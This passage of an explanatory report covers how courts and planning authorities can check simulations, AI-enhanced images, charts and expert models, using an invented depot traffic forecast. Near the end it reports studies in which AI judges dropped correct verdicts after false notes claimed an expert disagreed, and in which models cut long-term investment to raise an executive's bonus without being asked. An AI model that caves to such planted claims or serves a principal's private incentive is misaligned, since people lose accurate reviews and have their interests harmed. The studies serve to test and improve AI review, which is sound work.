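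A sharper picture can be less accurate. Suppose a blurred spot was equally likely to have been black (0) or white (10). If the tool leaves it mid-grey (5), the squared error is always 25. If the tool sharpens it by picking black or white at random, the squared error is 0 half the time and 100 the other half, averaging 50. Resch's *When AI Invents the Pixels* cites a 2024 proof of a similar trade-off, in which a restoration that looks perfectly realistic has at least twice the unavoidable uncertainty.

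The judge excluded the enhanced video. Puloka's expert, a filmmaker with no forensic training, didn't know what videos the enhancement tool was trained on or whether it used generative AI. Forensic video analysts hadn't reviewed the tool and couldn't reproduce its results. The judge wrote that the output "does not show with integrity what actually happened". He also feared a long side-trial about the software. Jurors saw the original recording and convicted Puloka.

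The Vermont expert didn't know how his software worked either, but other crash experts already used it. The Topaz tool wasn't established among forensic analysts, and its popularity with filmmakers didn't make up for that. Likewise, a tool's popularity with property marketers shouldn't count as evidence that its visualisations of the depot are reliable.

*Puloka* is a trial-court ruling and doesn't bind other courts. As of December 2025, Resch knew of no published US decision that approved generative enhancement as trial evidence. Lawyers are likely to keep offering it. In *Generative AI as Courtroom Evidence*, Feigenson and Carney (2025) expect them to use AI to create camera angles that nobody filmed, usually without intending to deceive.

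In September 2026 an Arizona appeals court ruled on a video in which AI generated the whole performance. Gabriel Horcasitas had killed Christopher Pelkey in a road rage shooting. At the sentencing, Pelkey's sister played an AI video of her brother speaking words she had written. The figure said AI had recreated it, but also called the video a true representation of him. The judge said, "I loved that AI", and imposed 10.5 years. Prosecutors had asked for nine.

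An Arizona appeals court upheld a manslaughter conviction but ordered a new sentencing because of an AI-generated video of the victim. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), the judges found that the video presented the beliefs of the victim's sister as the victim's own and wrote that "No disclaimer could cure that error". A caption reading "artist's impression" can also fail to correct the impression a picture gives if everything else about it suggests that it is accurate.

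Suspicion alone doesn't get a video excluded. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes *State v. Amyda*, in which a defendant argued that AI could have fabricated a video of a sexual assault. Iowa's Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he had no evidence that anyone had manipulated the video, and the victim had recognised her bedroom, her clothing and the tattoo on his hand.

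A counterparty who suspects AI enhancement should look for the signs Resch lists: waxy skin, lettering or jewellery that changes shape between frames, and background lines that disappear behind a person and don't re-emerge. Light enhancement may leave no visible trace, so the counterparty should also request the original file, the software version and settings, any discarded attempts, and a version made with conventional methods.

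### Views of a building that doesn't exist yet

A developer usually shows a proposed building as a *photomontage*, a photograph of the site with a computer model of the building added. Two British guides, the Landscape Institute's *Visual Representation of Development Proposals* (2019) and Scottish Natural Heritage's *Visual Representation of Wind Farms* (2017), explain how to make one that others can check.

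For the most rigorous kind of photomontage, a surveyor records the position of the camera and of fixed objects in the photograph, such as lamp posts. The modeller places a virtual camera at the same point, confirms that the modelled lamp posts line up with the real ones, and then adds the building at its surveyed position and height. An image generator does none of this when it draws a depot from a written description.

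| Check | What to ask for | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | Surveyed coordinates and the reason for choosing the spot | A tree hides the depot there but not two steps away |
| Camera height | Height above the ground, normally about 1.5 metres | A low camera lets a hedge hide the building |
| Lens | Focal length and sensor size, normally 50 mm and full-frame | A wider lens makes the depot smaller |
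| Reference points | An overlay of surveyed objects on the photograph | The depot is too low or too far back |
| Season | Date and time, and a winter view if trees matter | Summer leaves hide what people will see in January |
| Printed size | The width of the image in millimetres | Someone has shrunk the image to fit a leaflet |
| Viewing distance | The correct distance, stated on the sheet | People look from too far away |

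Camera height can greatly change how much of a building is visible. Suppose the depot is 12 metres high and stands 200 metres away on flat ground, with a 2-metre hedge 10 metres in front of the camera. From 1.5 metres up, only the top half-metre of the depot is visible. From 1.7 metres, the top 4.3 metres are visible. A developer could follow the guidance exactly and still show almost nothing of the depot, so residents should ask for a second view from a gap in the hedge.

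The lens matters just as much, because an object's size on the camera's sensor is the focal length multiplied by the object's real size and divided by its distance. From 200 metres away, a 50 mm lens makes a 60-metre-wide depot 15 mm wide on a sensor that is 36 mm wide. The Landscape Institute's standard print on an A3 sheet is 390 mm wide, so the depot is 162.5 mm wide on paper. With a 24 mm lens, it is 7.2 mm wide on the sensor and 78 mm wide on paper, which is 48% of its width with the 50 mm lens.

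The 24 mm photograph is genuine, but it gives the right impression when held 26 cm from the eyes. The 50 mm print is correct at 54 cm, a comfortable arm's length, which is where most people will hold both. The developer can correct this without returning to the site by cropping the 24 mm photograph to the middle 48% of its width and enlarging that to 390 mm. Perspective depends on the camera's position, so the result matches the 50 mm view, with some loss of sharpness.

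Residents can test a print by standing at the viewpoint and holding it 54 cm from their eyes. A lamp post in the print should look as tall as the real one. If the real one looks twice as tall, the photographer probably used a wide lens.

Even the standard print may be too small. The Scottish guidance enlarges the central part of the photograph by 50% because turbines often looked bigger in reality than in earlier prints. That method would make the depot about 244 mm wide on paper. The authority should therefore choose the format before the developer submits any pictures.

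Image size and viewing distance are harder to control on screens. A 50 mm view shown 15 cm wide on a phone should be viewed from 21 cm, so at 35 cm the depot looks about 60% of its proper size. On a 3-metre screen at a public meeting, the correct distance is about 4 metres, and someone 12 metres away sees the depot at 35% of its proper size.

Using AI to make an accurate photomontage look more realistic can also change what it shows. The engineer can lay the outline from the original computer model over the finished picture and see whether the roofline has moved. *Preposterous Real Estate Listing Uses AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a Michigan listing for a ruined cabin whose lead image is an AI-generated cottage that wouldn't fit on the same foundation, though the listing did say that its concept images were only for inspiration. *AI-enhanced property photos raise transparency concerns*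 (Loc, 2026) reports that estate agents in Britain have used AI to add lawns that don't exist. These examples come from sales listings, but planning applicants and objectors can use the same tools. *People can’t stop AI-generating visions of San Francisco* (Pho, 2026) reports that people on both sides of the city's housing debate have made AI images of its future.

### Charts and maps

A chart can mislead even if every number in it is correct. Suppose the developer's bar chart shows average delay at the junction as 31 seconds without the depot and 40 with it. If the chart is 10 cm tall and its axis runs from 0 to 300 seconds, the difference between the bars is 3 mm. If an opponent starts the axis at 28 seconds, the second bar is four times as tall as the first. The axis should start at zero and end not far above the tallest bar.

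Knowing that a bar chart's axis starts above zero doesn't fully protect people from being misled by it. *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers* (2021), by Yang, Vargas Restrepo and colleagues, reports five studies of such charts. The charts made differences look larger to 83.5% of participants, and the effect persisted after the researchers had explained it. Doctoral students were susceptible too.

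Smoothing and the choice of moment can hide the worst part of a peak. Suppose the depot adds these delays in each five-minute period from 5 pm to 6 pm, with the same number of vehicles in each:

| Starts at | 5.00 | 5.05 | 5.10 | 5.15 | 5.20 | 5.25 | 5.30 | 5.35 | 5.40 | 5.45 | 5.50 | 5.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added seconds | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 20 | 26 | 22 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

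The average is 9 seconds, as the developer reported. A line chart of half-hour moving averages would peak at about 15 seconds instead of 26. An animation showing 5.05 would show almost no effect, while one showing 5.30 would show long queues. The authority should choose the moment itself, or ask for a speeded-up animation of the whole hour.

Charts also often leave out uncertainty. A dot at 12 seconds looks safe under a limit of 15, but with the model's own errors included, the 90% range runs from about 5 to 19 seconds. The developer could instead draw the much narrower range for the average of the twenty runs, about 11.3 to 12.7 seconds, which leaves out the model's errors. Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) tested a similar substitution in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*. People who saw the uncertainty in an average, instead of the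 spread of individual outcomes, overestimated a treatment's effect and were willing to pay more for it.

A map should have a colour break at the permit limit, and the developer should supply the number behind each colour so that the engineer can redraw the map. Streets that the model left out need their own colour, because residents may take a blank side street to mean no extra traffic.

Colour also affects what people notice. In *Evaluation of Artery Visualizations for Heart Disease Diagnosis* (Borkin et al., 2011), medical students looked for dangerous areas on diagrams of arteries. On flat diagrams, the students found 62% of these areas when the diagrams used rainbow colours and 91% when the colours changed gradually from one extreme to the other.

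### How animations sway viewers

Mock-jury experiments suggest that an animation can outweigh the physical evidence. In *Computer-Animated Displays and the Jury* (1997), Kassin and Dunn asked participants whether a man who fell from a building had slipped or jumped. The body had landed either close to the wall, which suggested a slip, or well away from it, which suggested a jump. A neutral animation of the fall led participants to judgments that fitted the physical evidence better. When each side animated its own theory, more participants reached conclusions that contradicted the physical evidence.

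Dunn, Salovey and Feigenson (2006), in *The Jury Persuaded (and Not)*, found that animation influenced mock jurors in a plane-crash case but not in a car-crash case. One likely reason is that people can already picture a car crash. Residents know what a traffic queue looks like, so the depot video may sway them less than an animation of smoke spreading through a warehouse.

These experiments are old, and today's videos look far more realistic, so the size of the effect may have changed. The results still support keeping useful animations while controlling how people first see them. The committee can read the written claim and the forecast before it watches anything. The developer can then show whichever of the twenty runs is closest to the average, from a camera position the authority chose, along with that run's worst five minutes.

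## Choosing who reviews the model and how

So far, one engineer working for the planning authority has done all the checks on the invented depot. The developer may think this engineer is too cautious, residents may think the engineer is not cautious enough, and a small town may not be able to afford an engineer. Courts, regulators and negotiators have other ways to get a model reviewed.

| Arrangement | Who pays | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer may test | If experts disagree |
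|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing expert | The party that hires the expert | Whatever the sponsor discloses | Whatever that party wants tested | The judge or authority chooses |
| Court-appointed expert | The parties (in Germany, usually the loser) | The court file and the site | The questions the court asks | The court chooses and gives reasons |
| Standing panel | In Florida, the state's hurricane fund | The model itself, on its owner's premises | Whether the model meets published standards | The panel votes |
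| Independent commission | In the Netherlands, the public authority | The developer's report | Whether the report contains what the decision needs | The authority decides and may reject the advice |
| Shared model | An outside funder or all the parties | The same model as everyone else | Any assumption | The parties argue about inputs |
| Adversarial collaboration | Both sides | The same data as the rival | The test both sides agreed on | The result counts as agreed, though each side may still interpret it differently |

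### Opposing experts, apart and together

An opposing expert has a strong motive to find faults. Nathaniel Adams, who discovered the undisclosed function in New York's DNA software, was working for the defence.

However, a party that hires experts can choose among them. Suppose the residents consult five traffic engineers, whose honest estimates of the depot's added delay average 12 seconds with a standard deviation of 3. The highest of five such estimates will be about 15.5 seconds on average, which is over the limit, and the residents may send only that engineer to the hearing. The authority should ask each side how many experts it consulted, though litigants can often keep that secret.

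Some courts question the experts together. The Land and Environment Court of New South Wales, which hears planning appeals, does this routinely. The experts first meet without the lawyers and write a joint statement of what they agree and disagree about. They then give evidence side by side, and the judge puts the same questions to all of them. In the depot case, the joint statement would probably settle the argument about counting weeks and leave the number of lorries in dispute. Each expert also has to answer in front of someone who can recognise a mistake. Questioning experts together doesn't help a party that has no expert, and a confident speaker may still do better than a careful one.

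### A court's own experts in Lliuya v. RWE

Saúl Luciano Lliuya owns a house in Huaraz, Peru, about 25 km from a glacial lake called Palcacocha. A flood from the lake killed several thousand people in 1941. Lliuya sued the German energy company RWE in Germany for a share of the cost of flood protection. He argued that its emissions had helped melt the glacier and raise the risk of another flood.

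A German claimant first has to present facts that would support the claim if true. The court may then put the disputed facts to an expert it appoints, as Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims* explains. In that case, the appeal court in Hamm appointed two experts, Rolf Katzenbach and Johannes Hübl, to estimate the chance that a flood would hit the claimant's house within 30 years.

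The judgment, Oberlandesgericht Hamm (2025), describes the experts' work. In May 2022 they visited the lake, surveyed it with a drone and built a three-dimensional model of the terrain. They simulated ice falling into the lake with two independent programs and checked each program against two past events there. They also worked backwards from the house and found that water would reach it only if a wave at the lake was at least 20 metres high.

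They estimated how often such a wave occurs by fitting a statistical curve to five events recorded between 2003 and 2024. The curve gave roughly one such wave every 3,000 years, which makes the chance of at least one in 30 years 1 − (1 − 1/3,000)³⁰, or about 1%. Five events are very little data for estimating something so rare.

The experts also corrected themselves. In their first report, the smallest flood that could reach the house was 50 to 100 cm deep there and moved at less than 1 metre a second. After they accounted for erosion and sediment, it was at most 20 cm deep but moved at 1.5 to 1.7 metres a second. They still thought the flood wouldn't damage the building.

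Lliuya's expert put the risk at 10% or even 20%, because thawing permafrost weakens the rock, according to Baker McKenzie's *Germany milestone decision gives a tailwind to climate lawsuits against companies* (2025). The court replied that the danger would not be imminent enough even if it multiplied the 1% estimate by the claimant's "climate factor" of 2 or 4. That calculation gives at most 4%, so the two sides must have disagreed about more than the factor.

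Verfassungsblog's *Success Without Victory* (2025) criticises the court's experts for leaving out rockfalls and for projecting past frequencies forward without allowing for climate change. The experts had left out rockfalls for reasons including the type of rock around Lake Palcacocha and the absence of any recorded rockfall there in 83 years. They had rejected the climate factor because they had no local permafrost data, but the article argues that the court should have had the data collected.

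In January 2024, Lliuya also argued that the experts should have considered two other lakes nearby. The court refused to add them because Lliuya, as a local mountain guide, could have raised this before the site visit, and a second visit would have delayed the case by years. A counterparty should therefore comment on the expert's instructions before the work starts, and ask for results under each side's assumptions.

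Appointing neutral experts didn't end the argument about bias. Lliuya asked the court to remove one of them, Katzenbach, which postponed the ruling from 14 April to 28 May 2025, according to Wuppertal Institute's *A Historic Verdict for Global Climate Justice* (2025). The court found "clearly no grounds" for concern, Table.Media's *Lliuya v. RWE* (2025) reports. The court dismissed the claim and ordered Lliuya to pay the costs of the appeal. The case took almost ten years, and CMS's *Hamm Higher Regional Court dismisses Lliuya v RWE climate action* puts the court and expert costs at around €800,000.

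### Standing panels for proprietary models

Insurers use computer models of hurricanes to set prices, and the companies that own the models guard them as trade secrets. Florida created a commission in 1995 to audit the models, and it accepts those of seven vendors, according to Insurance Journal.

The 2025 report of the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology describes the procedure. A vendor submits documents, the commission lists their deficiencies, and the vendor corrects them. A group of specialists, the Professional Team, then inspects the model on site, so the code never has to leave the vendor's premises. The *Professional Team Report* (2025) on Verisk's hurricane model records four days of inspection in March 2025 and another in April. Software engineers, an information security manager and an outside peer reviewer took part for Verisk. The commission also accepts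 a public model run by Florida International University, and the *Professional Team Report* on that model describes a three-day inspection in May.

A panel like this depends on the expertise of its members. In November 2025 its seats for experts in statistics, meteorology and insurance finance were all vacant, according to the commission's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025). The panel also has to keep up with changes to the software. When Moody's asked it in June 2025 to accept an updated platform, the acting chair replied six days later, after reviewing the update with input from two members of the Professional Team (the commission's letter gives both dates).

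California now reviews wildfire models before insurers may use them to set prices. The review took six months, was open to the public and covered models from Verisk, Karen Clark and Company, and Moody's, according to the California Department of Insurance (2025). The campaign group Consumer Watchdog took part in the Verisk review, the first to finish. According to Wittasek's *The First PRID*, the group complained that anyone wanting to join a future review would have to check the department's website every day.

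California insurers have also filed prices that use Z-FIRE, a machine-learned wildfire score from the company ZestyAI. Because the score is learned, reviewers have to rely more on how well it predicts damage from fires that were not in its training data.

A panel approves the model but not each use of it. An insurer can put the wrong roof type into an approved hurricane model, and a developer could put 40 lorries an hour into an approved traffic model.

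### A commission that reviews developers' reports

In the Netherlands, consultants usually write a project's environmental report, and the Netherlands Commission for Environmental Assessment reviews many of these reports. The commission has existed since 1987 and takes no part in deciding on the project. It assembles a new group of experts for each review, and its advice is not binding (Laeven, 2012, *EIA/SEA quality review in the Netherlands*). In one case, it found that a report on Schiphol Airport lacked information on nitrogen, carbon dioxide and noise.

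The commission publishes unusually clear figures on what review achieves. In 2017 it found major shortcomings in 70% of the reports it reviewed, according to its *Advisory reports in the Netherlands*. Authorities resubmitted half of those after amendment, and 80% of the resubmitted reports were complete. So out of every 100 reports, 30 were complete at first, 28 became complete after amendment, 7 were still incomplete when resubmitted, and 35 were never resubmitted. The figures don't show whether anyone fixed those 35 or how many decisions changed. They also measure missing information, which is easier to correct than a biased forecast.

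Dutch authorities have had to pay for reviews since mid-2014, and the law now requires fewer of them. The commission issued about 25% fewer reports in 2015 than in 2014, according to its *Annual report 2015*. Its later *Fewer advisory reports* cites research showing that the high fees put off many municipalities. The commission had heard the same from smaller municipalities, which are the least likely to have their own traffic engineer.

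### Shared models and agreed tests

Negotiators can avoid a contest between rival models by using one that neither side controls. In the 1970s, governments at the UN Conference on the Law of the Sea discussed what companies should pay to mine metals from the deep seabed. Developing countries wanted a large share of the proceeds, and industrial countries warned that heavy charges would deter mining. Nobody knew how profitable the mining would be.

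In 1978 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led by J. D. Nyhart published a cost model of a seabed mine. Delegates could enter a proposed charge and see how it affected the mine's return, which drew attention to the timing of payments. For a company that needs a 15% annual return, a $50 million fee at the start is about four times as costly as the same fee ten years later. The 1982 treaty let companies choose between a charge on production and a lower charge combined with a share of profits. The expected mining boom didn't follow, and governments dropped the detailed payment terms in 1994. The model had helped them reach an agreement, but it couldn't predict metal prices.

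A newer MIT model has been used in talks on seabed royalties. The International Seabed Authority warned in a 2022 briefing that royalties for mining on land are typically 4% to 6%, but that countries calculate them on different amounts. The MIT model uses the gross value of the metal, so a 6% royalty on metal worth $100 would be $6. If a country let the company first deduct $30 for transport and insurance, the royalty would be $4.20. Parties that share a model therefore still have to agree on its definitions.

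In an *adversarial collaboration*, rivals design a test together and say beforehand what each result would mean. Daniel Kahneman, who promoted the idea, reported in 2010 that day-to-day happiness stopped rising with income beyond about $75,000. Matthew Killingsworth found in 2021 that it kept rising. They reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and reported in 2023 that happiness kept rising with income for most people but levelled off among the least happy fifth.

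Rivals don't always settle their differences by agreeing on predictions to test. Supporters of two theories of consciousness did this, and researchers tested the predictions on 256 people. The results, published in 2025, contradicted important predictions of both theories, but neither side gave up its theory.

The depot dispute suits an agreed test because it depends mostly on the number of lorries. Raising the number from 40 to 54 an hour raised the forecast from 12 to 16.8 seconds, about a third of a second per extra lorry. At that rate, the forecast reaches 15 seconds at about 49 lorries an hour. At 33 it falls to about 9.6 seconds, low enough to meet the written claim's requirement of a 90% chance of staying within the limit. The developer and residents could draw five recently opened depots at random from planning registers and pay someone to count the lorries. They could agree that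 the residents will drop their objection if the average is 33 an hour or lower, that the developer will redesign the depot if it is 49 or higher, and that they will negotiate a cap on evening lorries if it falls in between.

### What reviewers find with and without the logs

Reviewers who read only a finished report miss most of the errors in it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises trials in which researchers planted errors in scientific papers. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of the ten major errors, and 68% didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine errors, and short training helped only a little.

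Correcting an error doesn't always change the result much. Gunsilius and colleagues reran the immigration experiment by Miao and colleagues and noticed several mismatches in the data file that came with it. The corrected file gave very similar results.

Selective reporting is harder to detect than a planted error because the finished report may contain no error. Most of the opposing reports in the Miao experiment passed review because reviewers only had to decide whether the analysis in front of them contained a serious mistake, which they could do correctly without learning anything about the other 99 analyses.

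The modeller's log might show the following for the depot:

| Time | What the modeller changed | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2.10 pm | Nothing yet: empty site as baseline, 54 lorries an hour | 18.8 seconds |
| 2.40 pm | Compared the depot with the builder's yard back in use | 16.8 seconds |
| 3.15 pm | Left out the two busiest depots | 12.0 seconds |
| 3.50 pm | Ran twenty seeds and kept the lowest | 9 seconds |

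A reviewer who reads only the final report sees a defensible baseline, a plausible reason for leaving out two depots and a run that anyone can repeat. The log shows that every change lowered the forecast and that the modeller stopped making changes once the forecast was comfortably within the limit. The first two changes might still be right, but the authority now knows which decisions to examine.

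Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, measured how much logs help an AI auditor find false claims. They took 50 claims from the reports of an AI research system they had built, falsified 25, and asked the auditor to find the false ones. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of false claims it caught and the share of the claims it flagged that were false. A perfect score is 1. The auditor scored 0.965 with the full logs and 0.268 with only the report, which is lower than the 0.67 it would have got by calling every claim false.

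Logs and an AI agent to search them also helped human reviewers. Eight reviewers had an hour to find errors planted in a research paper. The four with only the paper and code found an average of 0.25 errors each, and the four who also had the logs and agent found 3.50. The sample is very small, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the logs from that of the agent.

Logs help less when they are badly organised. In one test on another system's records, all three auditors missed that someone had deleted a warning from the report, because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments. A counterparty should therefore ask the sponsor for an index that links each reported figure to the run behind it. The planted errors were also contradictions between the report and the record. A biased choice that is accurately logged creates no such contradiction, so someone still has to judge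 the choice.

### Parties that can't afford an expert

A developer can usually spend more on a model than residents can spend on checking it. One solution is for the developer to pay for the reviewer but not choose them. Massachusetts law lets a local board charge an applicant for a consultant the board chooses. The applicant can challenge the choice only by arguing that the consultant has a conflict of interest or lacks the minimum qualifications.

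Residents can also have an AI agent check the files for a few dollars. Until recently, agents were too unreliable for this. In *REPRO-Bench* (2025), the best of three existing agents was right only 21.4% of the time when it assessed whether social science papers were reproducible. The agents that reproduced published results in 2026 were far better.

Agents and people notice different things. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review*, Lee, Szegda and colleagues (2026) had four versions of a Claude agent review 72 student statistics projects that other students had already reviewed, with an instructor checking their work. Each version raised only about a third of the problems the human reviewers had found, but also found many plausible problems that those reviewers had missed, often by running the code. For example, agents found programs that tested a model on simulated data instead of the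 real data. All four versions missed 271 of the human reviewers' points, and more than half of these were about what the results meant or whether the argument made sense. An agent reviewing the depot model might notice a missing day of counts but not question the comparison between a new depot and a derelict builder's yard.

*Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (2026) found a similar difference when an AI judge and human judges scored statistical reports for defendants who allege racial bias in sentencing. The AI and the humans disagreed most about how well the reports handled the limits of the data (0.75 against 0.94). A person should therefore decide whether the data are good enough for the purpose.

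Several agents may make the same mistake. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine AI judges that was worth only about two independent votes once researchers allowed for shared errors. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a model from a different company can catch errors that a reviewer running the same model misses, though the reviewer's ability matters as much.

A party can steer its reviewer as easily as a sponsor can steer its analyst. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave AI judges the tools to check whether other agents had completed a task. The judges then received a false note saying that a domain expert had already reached the opposite of their original verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of their correct verdicts. In one case a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had arrived, then deferred to the supposed expert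 and marked the work incomplete.

The two Claude judges changed correct verdicts more often when they investigated for longer. False notes claiming failure did more damage than false notes claiming success on four of the five sets of tasks. Stating that an error existed influenced the judge far more than asking it to check for one. An agent may therefore agree with residents who write "our consultant has confirmed that this forecast is wrong", when "check whether the lorry numbers match the gate logs" would have got a more useful answer.

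Merely telling an agent whom it works for can change its decisions. In *Loyalty Capture* (2026), models that reported to a chief executive cut long-term investment to raise short-term earnings when the executive's bonus depended on those earnings, although nobody had asked them to. Explicitly telling them to disregard the bonus did more to prevent this than a general reminder about other people's interests.

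Residents should therefore leave their own position out of the prompt, or run the review twice, once as if for the developer and once as if for an opponent, and investigate any findings that differ. They should also publish their prompts and the agent's full answers, since they are asking the developer for the same. They need to check the provider's terms before uploading anything confidential. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a study of understaffed public defenders' offices, notes that many providers use customers' records to train their models.

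### A ten-day review

If the authority can pay for ten days of an engineer's time, it could divide them like this:

| Step | Days |
|---|---|
| Agree the written claim, the questions and the reviewer with both sides | 0.5 |
| Read the data, code and run log before the developer's report | 1 |
| Rerun the model with new seeds and compare the log with the computing bill | 1.5 |
| Trace the lorry numbers and traffic counts to their sources | 2 |
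| Test past forecasts and run the agreed alternatives | 2 |
| Have two AI agents from different companies review the files, and check what they find | 1 |
| Question the developer's modeller and the residents' representative together | 1 |
| Write up the findings, including what remains in dispute | 1 |

The authority can propose three engineers and let each side strike out one. The chosen engineer reads the developer's report only after running the model, because an engineer who already knows that the developer got 9 seconds may stop looking after getting 9 seconds too. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) applies the same reasoning to scientific review, proposing that reviewers see evidence generated from the running code before they read the author's account. The journal or conference, not the author, would control how that evidence is produced.

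The AI agents also need testing. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) recommends comparing AI judges' verdicts with and without added context, reporting each judge separately and trying them on answers of known quality. The engineer can do the last by planting five errors in a copy of the depot files. If an agent finds four of the five along with eight real errors, the files probably contain about ten real errors (8 ÷ 0.8), so about two remain undiscovered. The estimate is rough because planted errors may be easier to find than real ones.

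If the authority can afford only two days, the engineer should spend one on the run log and the other on the lorry numbers. These checks would have exposed the use of the lowest of twenty runs and the omission of two depots, which together account for most of the fall from 18.8 seconds to 9.

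## Deciding what weight the simulation deserves

The planning committee has three figures for the invented depot. The developer published 9 seconds, the engineer's twenty runs averaged 12, and that average rose to 16.8 when the engineer added the two omitted depots. The committee can ignore the forecast, rely on it partly, or approve the depot on conditions that protect the town if the forecast is wrong. Courts have the most detailed rules on when to ignore a forecast and when to give it less weight.

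### Excluding evidence and discounting it

In a US jury trial, the judge can keep an expert's opinion from the jury, which is called *exclusion*. If the judge admits the opinion, the jurors decide how much *weight* to give it. Suppose the average depot adds 12 seconds and a developer forecasts that theirs will add 9. Someone who never hears the forecast will expect 12 seconds, someone who trusts it completely will expect 9, and someone who gives it a third of the weight will expect 11.

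Exclusion can also end a case, because a party that needs an expert to prove its claim usually loses without one, as LeDoux did when her expert's report cited invented articles.

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party offering a qualified expert must show the judge that the expert's opinion will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. In *Daubert* (1993), the Supreme Court made trial judges responsible for this screening and suggested that they consider whether the method has been tested and how often it goes wrong. It also described cross-examination and contrary evidence as the proper way to attack evidence that is "shaky but admissible".

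Furman (2026) reports in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many judges treated Rule 702's requirements as matters of weight and left them to the jury. Jesse Furman, a federal judge, chairs the committee that drafts changes to the evidence rules. Since a 2023 amendment, Rule 702 has stated that the party offering expert testimony must show that the testimony more likely than not meets each requirement. The committee now proposes to write the same standard into the general rule on admissibility.

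If the depot dispute went to a federal jury trial, a judge could reasonably exclude the 9-second figure, because reporting the lowest of twenty runs isn't a reliable method. Competent engineers could defend either the builder's yard or the empty site as the baseline, so the jury should hear both. The two omitted depots are a harder case. If the modeller had a consistent reason for calling them atypical, the omission affects how much weight the forecast deserves. If the modeller left them out because they were busy, the forecast arguably doesn't rest on sufficient data.

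### A proposed rule for AI evidence without an expert

Rule 702 applies to experts, so a traffic engineer who testifies about the depot forecast has to defend the model. But the developer could instead call the office clerk who typed in the counts and printed the result. The clerk offers no opinion, so Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply. Furman's committee gives the example of facial recognition evidence from a witness who merely "pressed the button". A party might also submit the output with only a certificate that a computer produced it, which shows that the output is authentic but not that it is right. The committee thinks the rule against hearsay probably doesn't help either, because its remedy is cross-examination, which is impossible with a program.

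The law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes, in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant did it.

The committee published a proposed Rule 707 for comment in August 2025 to close this gap, and redrafted it in May 2026. Under the new draft, a party offering AI output without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements if a human witness giving the same conclusion would have to. The party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though in exceptional circumstances the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The party would also have to give its opponent reasonable notice. The draft defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions,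 recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, which is broad enough to also cover many conventional traffic models.

An explanatory note lists what judges should consider. The engineer's findings already answer most of it for the depot.

| Question for the judge | Answer for the depot model |
|---|---|
| Are the inputs sufficient, and do the training data represent the case at hand? | No junction in the training records was as busy as this one |
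| Has anyone validated the process in similar circumstances? | On 20 existing depots, it did no better than the average of the other depots |
| What records does the system keep or delete, and can someone reproduce or audit the output? | The developer's seed gives 9 seconds again, but new seeds average 12 |
| Have independent evaluators tested it, and do they and the opponent have access? | Only the authority's engineer has tested it, after a formal request |
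| Does the opponent know how and why it works? | The developer's public report didn't mention the two omitted depots |

A counterparty can put the same questions to a sponsor today, whatever happens to the rule.

It may be impossible to explain how a learned model reached a particular result. The note recommends that judges usually treat such a model as unreliable unless an expert can describe its training and show, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. It also suggests warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

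### Why Rule 707 stalled

Commenters disagreed about whether the country needs the rule. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the Justice Department argued the rule "would serve little purpose" because existing rules already apply to AI evidence. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association disagreed because parties already offer AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule because AI output often functions like expert testimony.

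Most commenters thought the original term, "machine-generated" evidence, was too broad, and the law firm Proskauer notes that the American Association for Justice formally objected to the rule's breadth. A witness at a January hearing of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) wanted standards written for machines rather than borrowed from a rule about human experts.

According to the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), the proposed rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence. A rule for AI evidence offered without an expert might lead some parties to go without an expert. The May note says this is not the intention and predicts that parties will ordinarily find the standards impossible to meet without one. Commenters split on whether to require an expert every time, and the committee compromised with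 an exception for exceptional circumstances.

On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to seek comments on the new draft. It wanted specialists in technology and law to examine the text first and help it decide whether a rule is necessary. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the rule's earliest possible start date more than three years away.

The committee scheduled that discussion for 15 October in Boston. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules. Any new round of comments would need approval from the parent committee, which next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Judicial Committee Schedules Another Meeting on Evidence Rules*. For now, judges have no special rule for AI output offered without an expert.

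A companion draft on deepfakes is also on hold. It would require a party alleging that AI fabricated an item to provide evidence of this, and the other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had faced such a challenge.

### Modelling a market that never existed

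While the committee was considering stricter screening of AI evidence, an appeals court ruled that a trial judge had screened two experts too strictly. The experts used conventional economic models, but these posed the same problem as many simulations because they described a world that nobody could observe.

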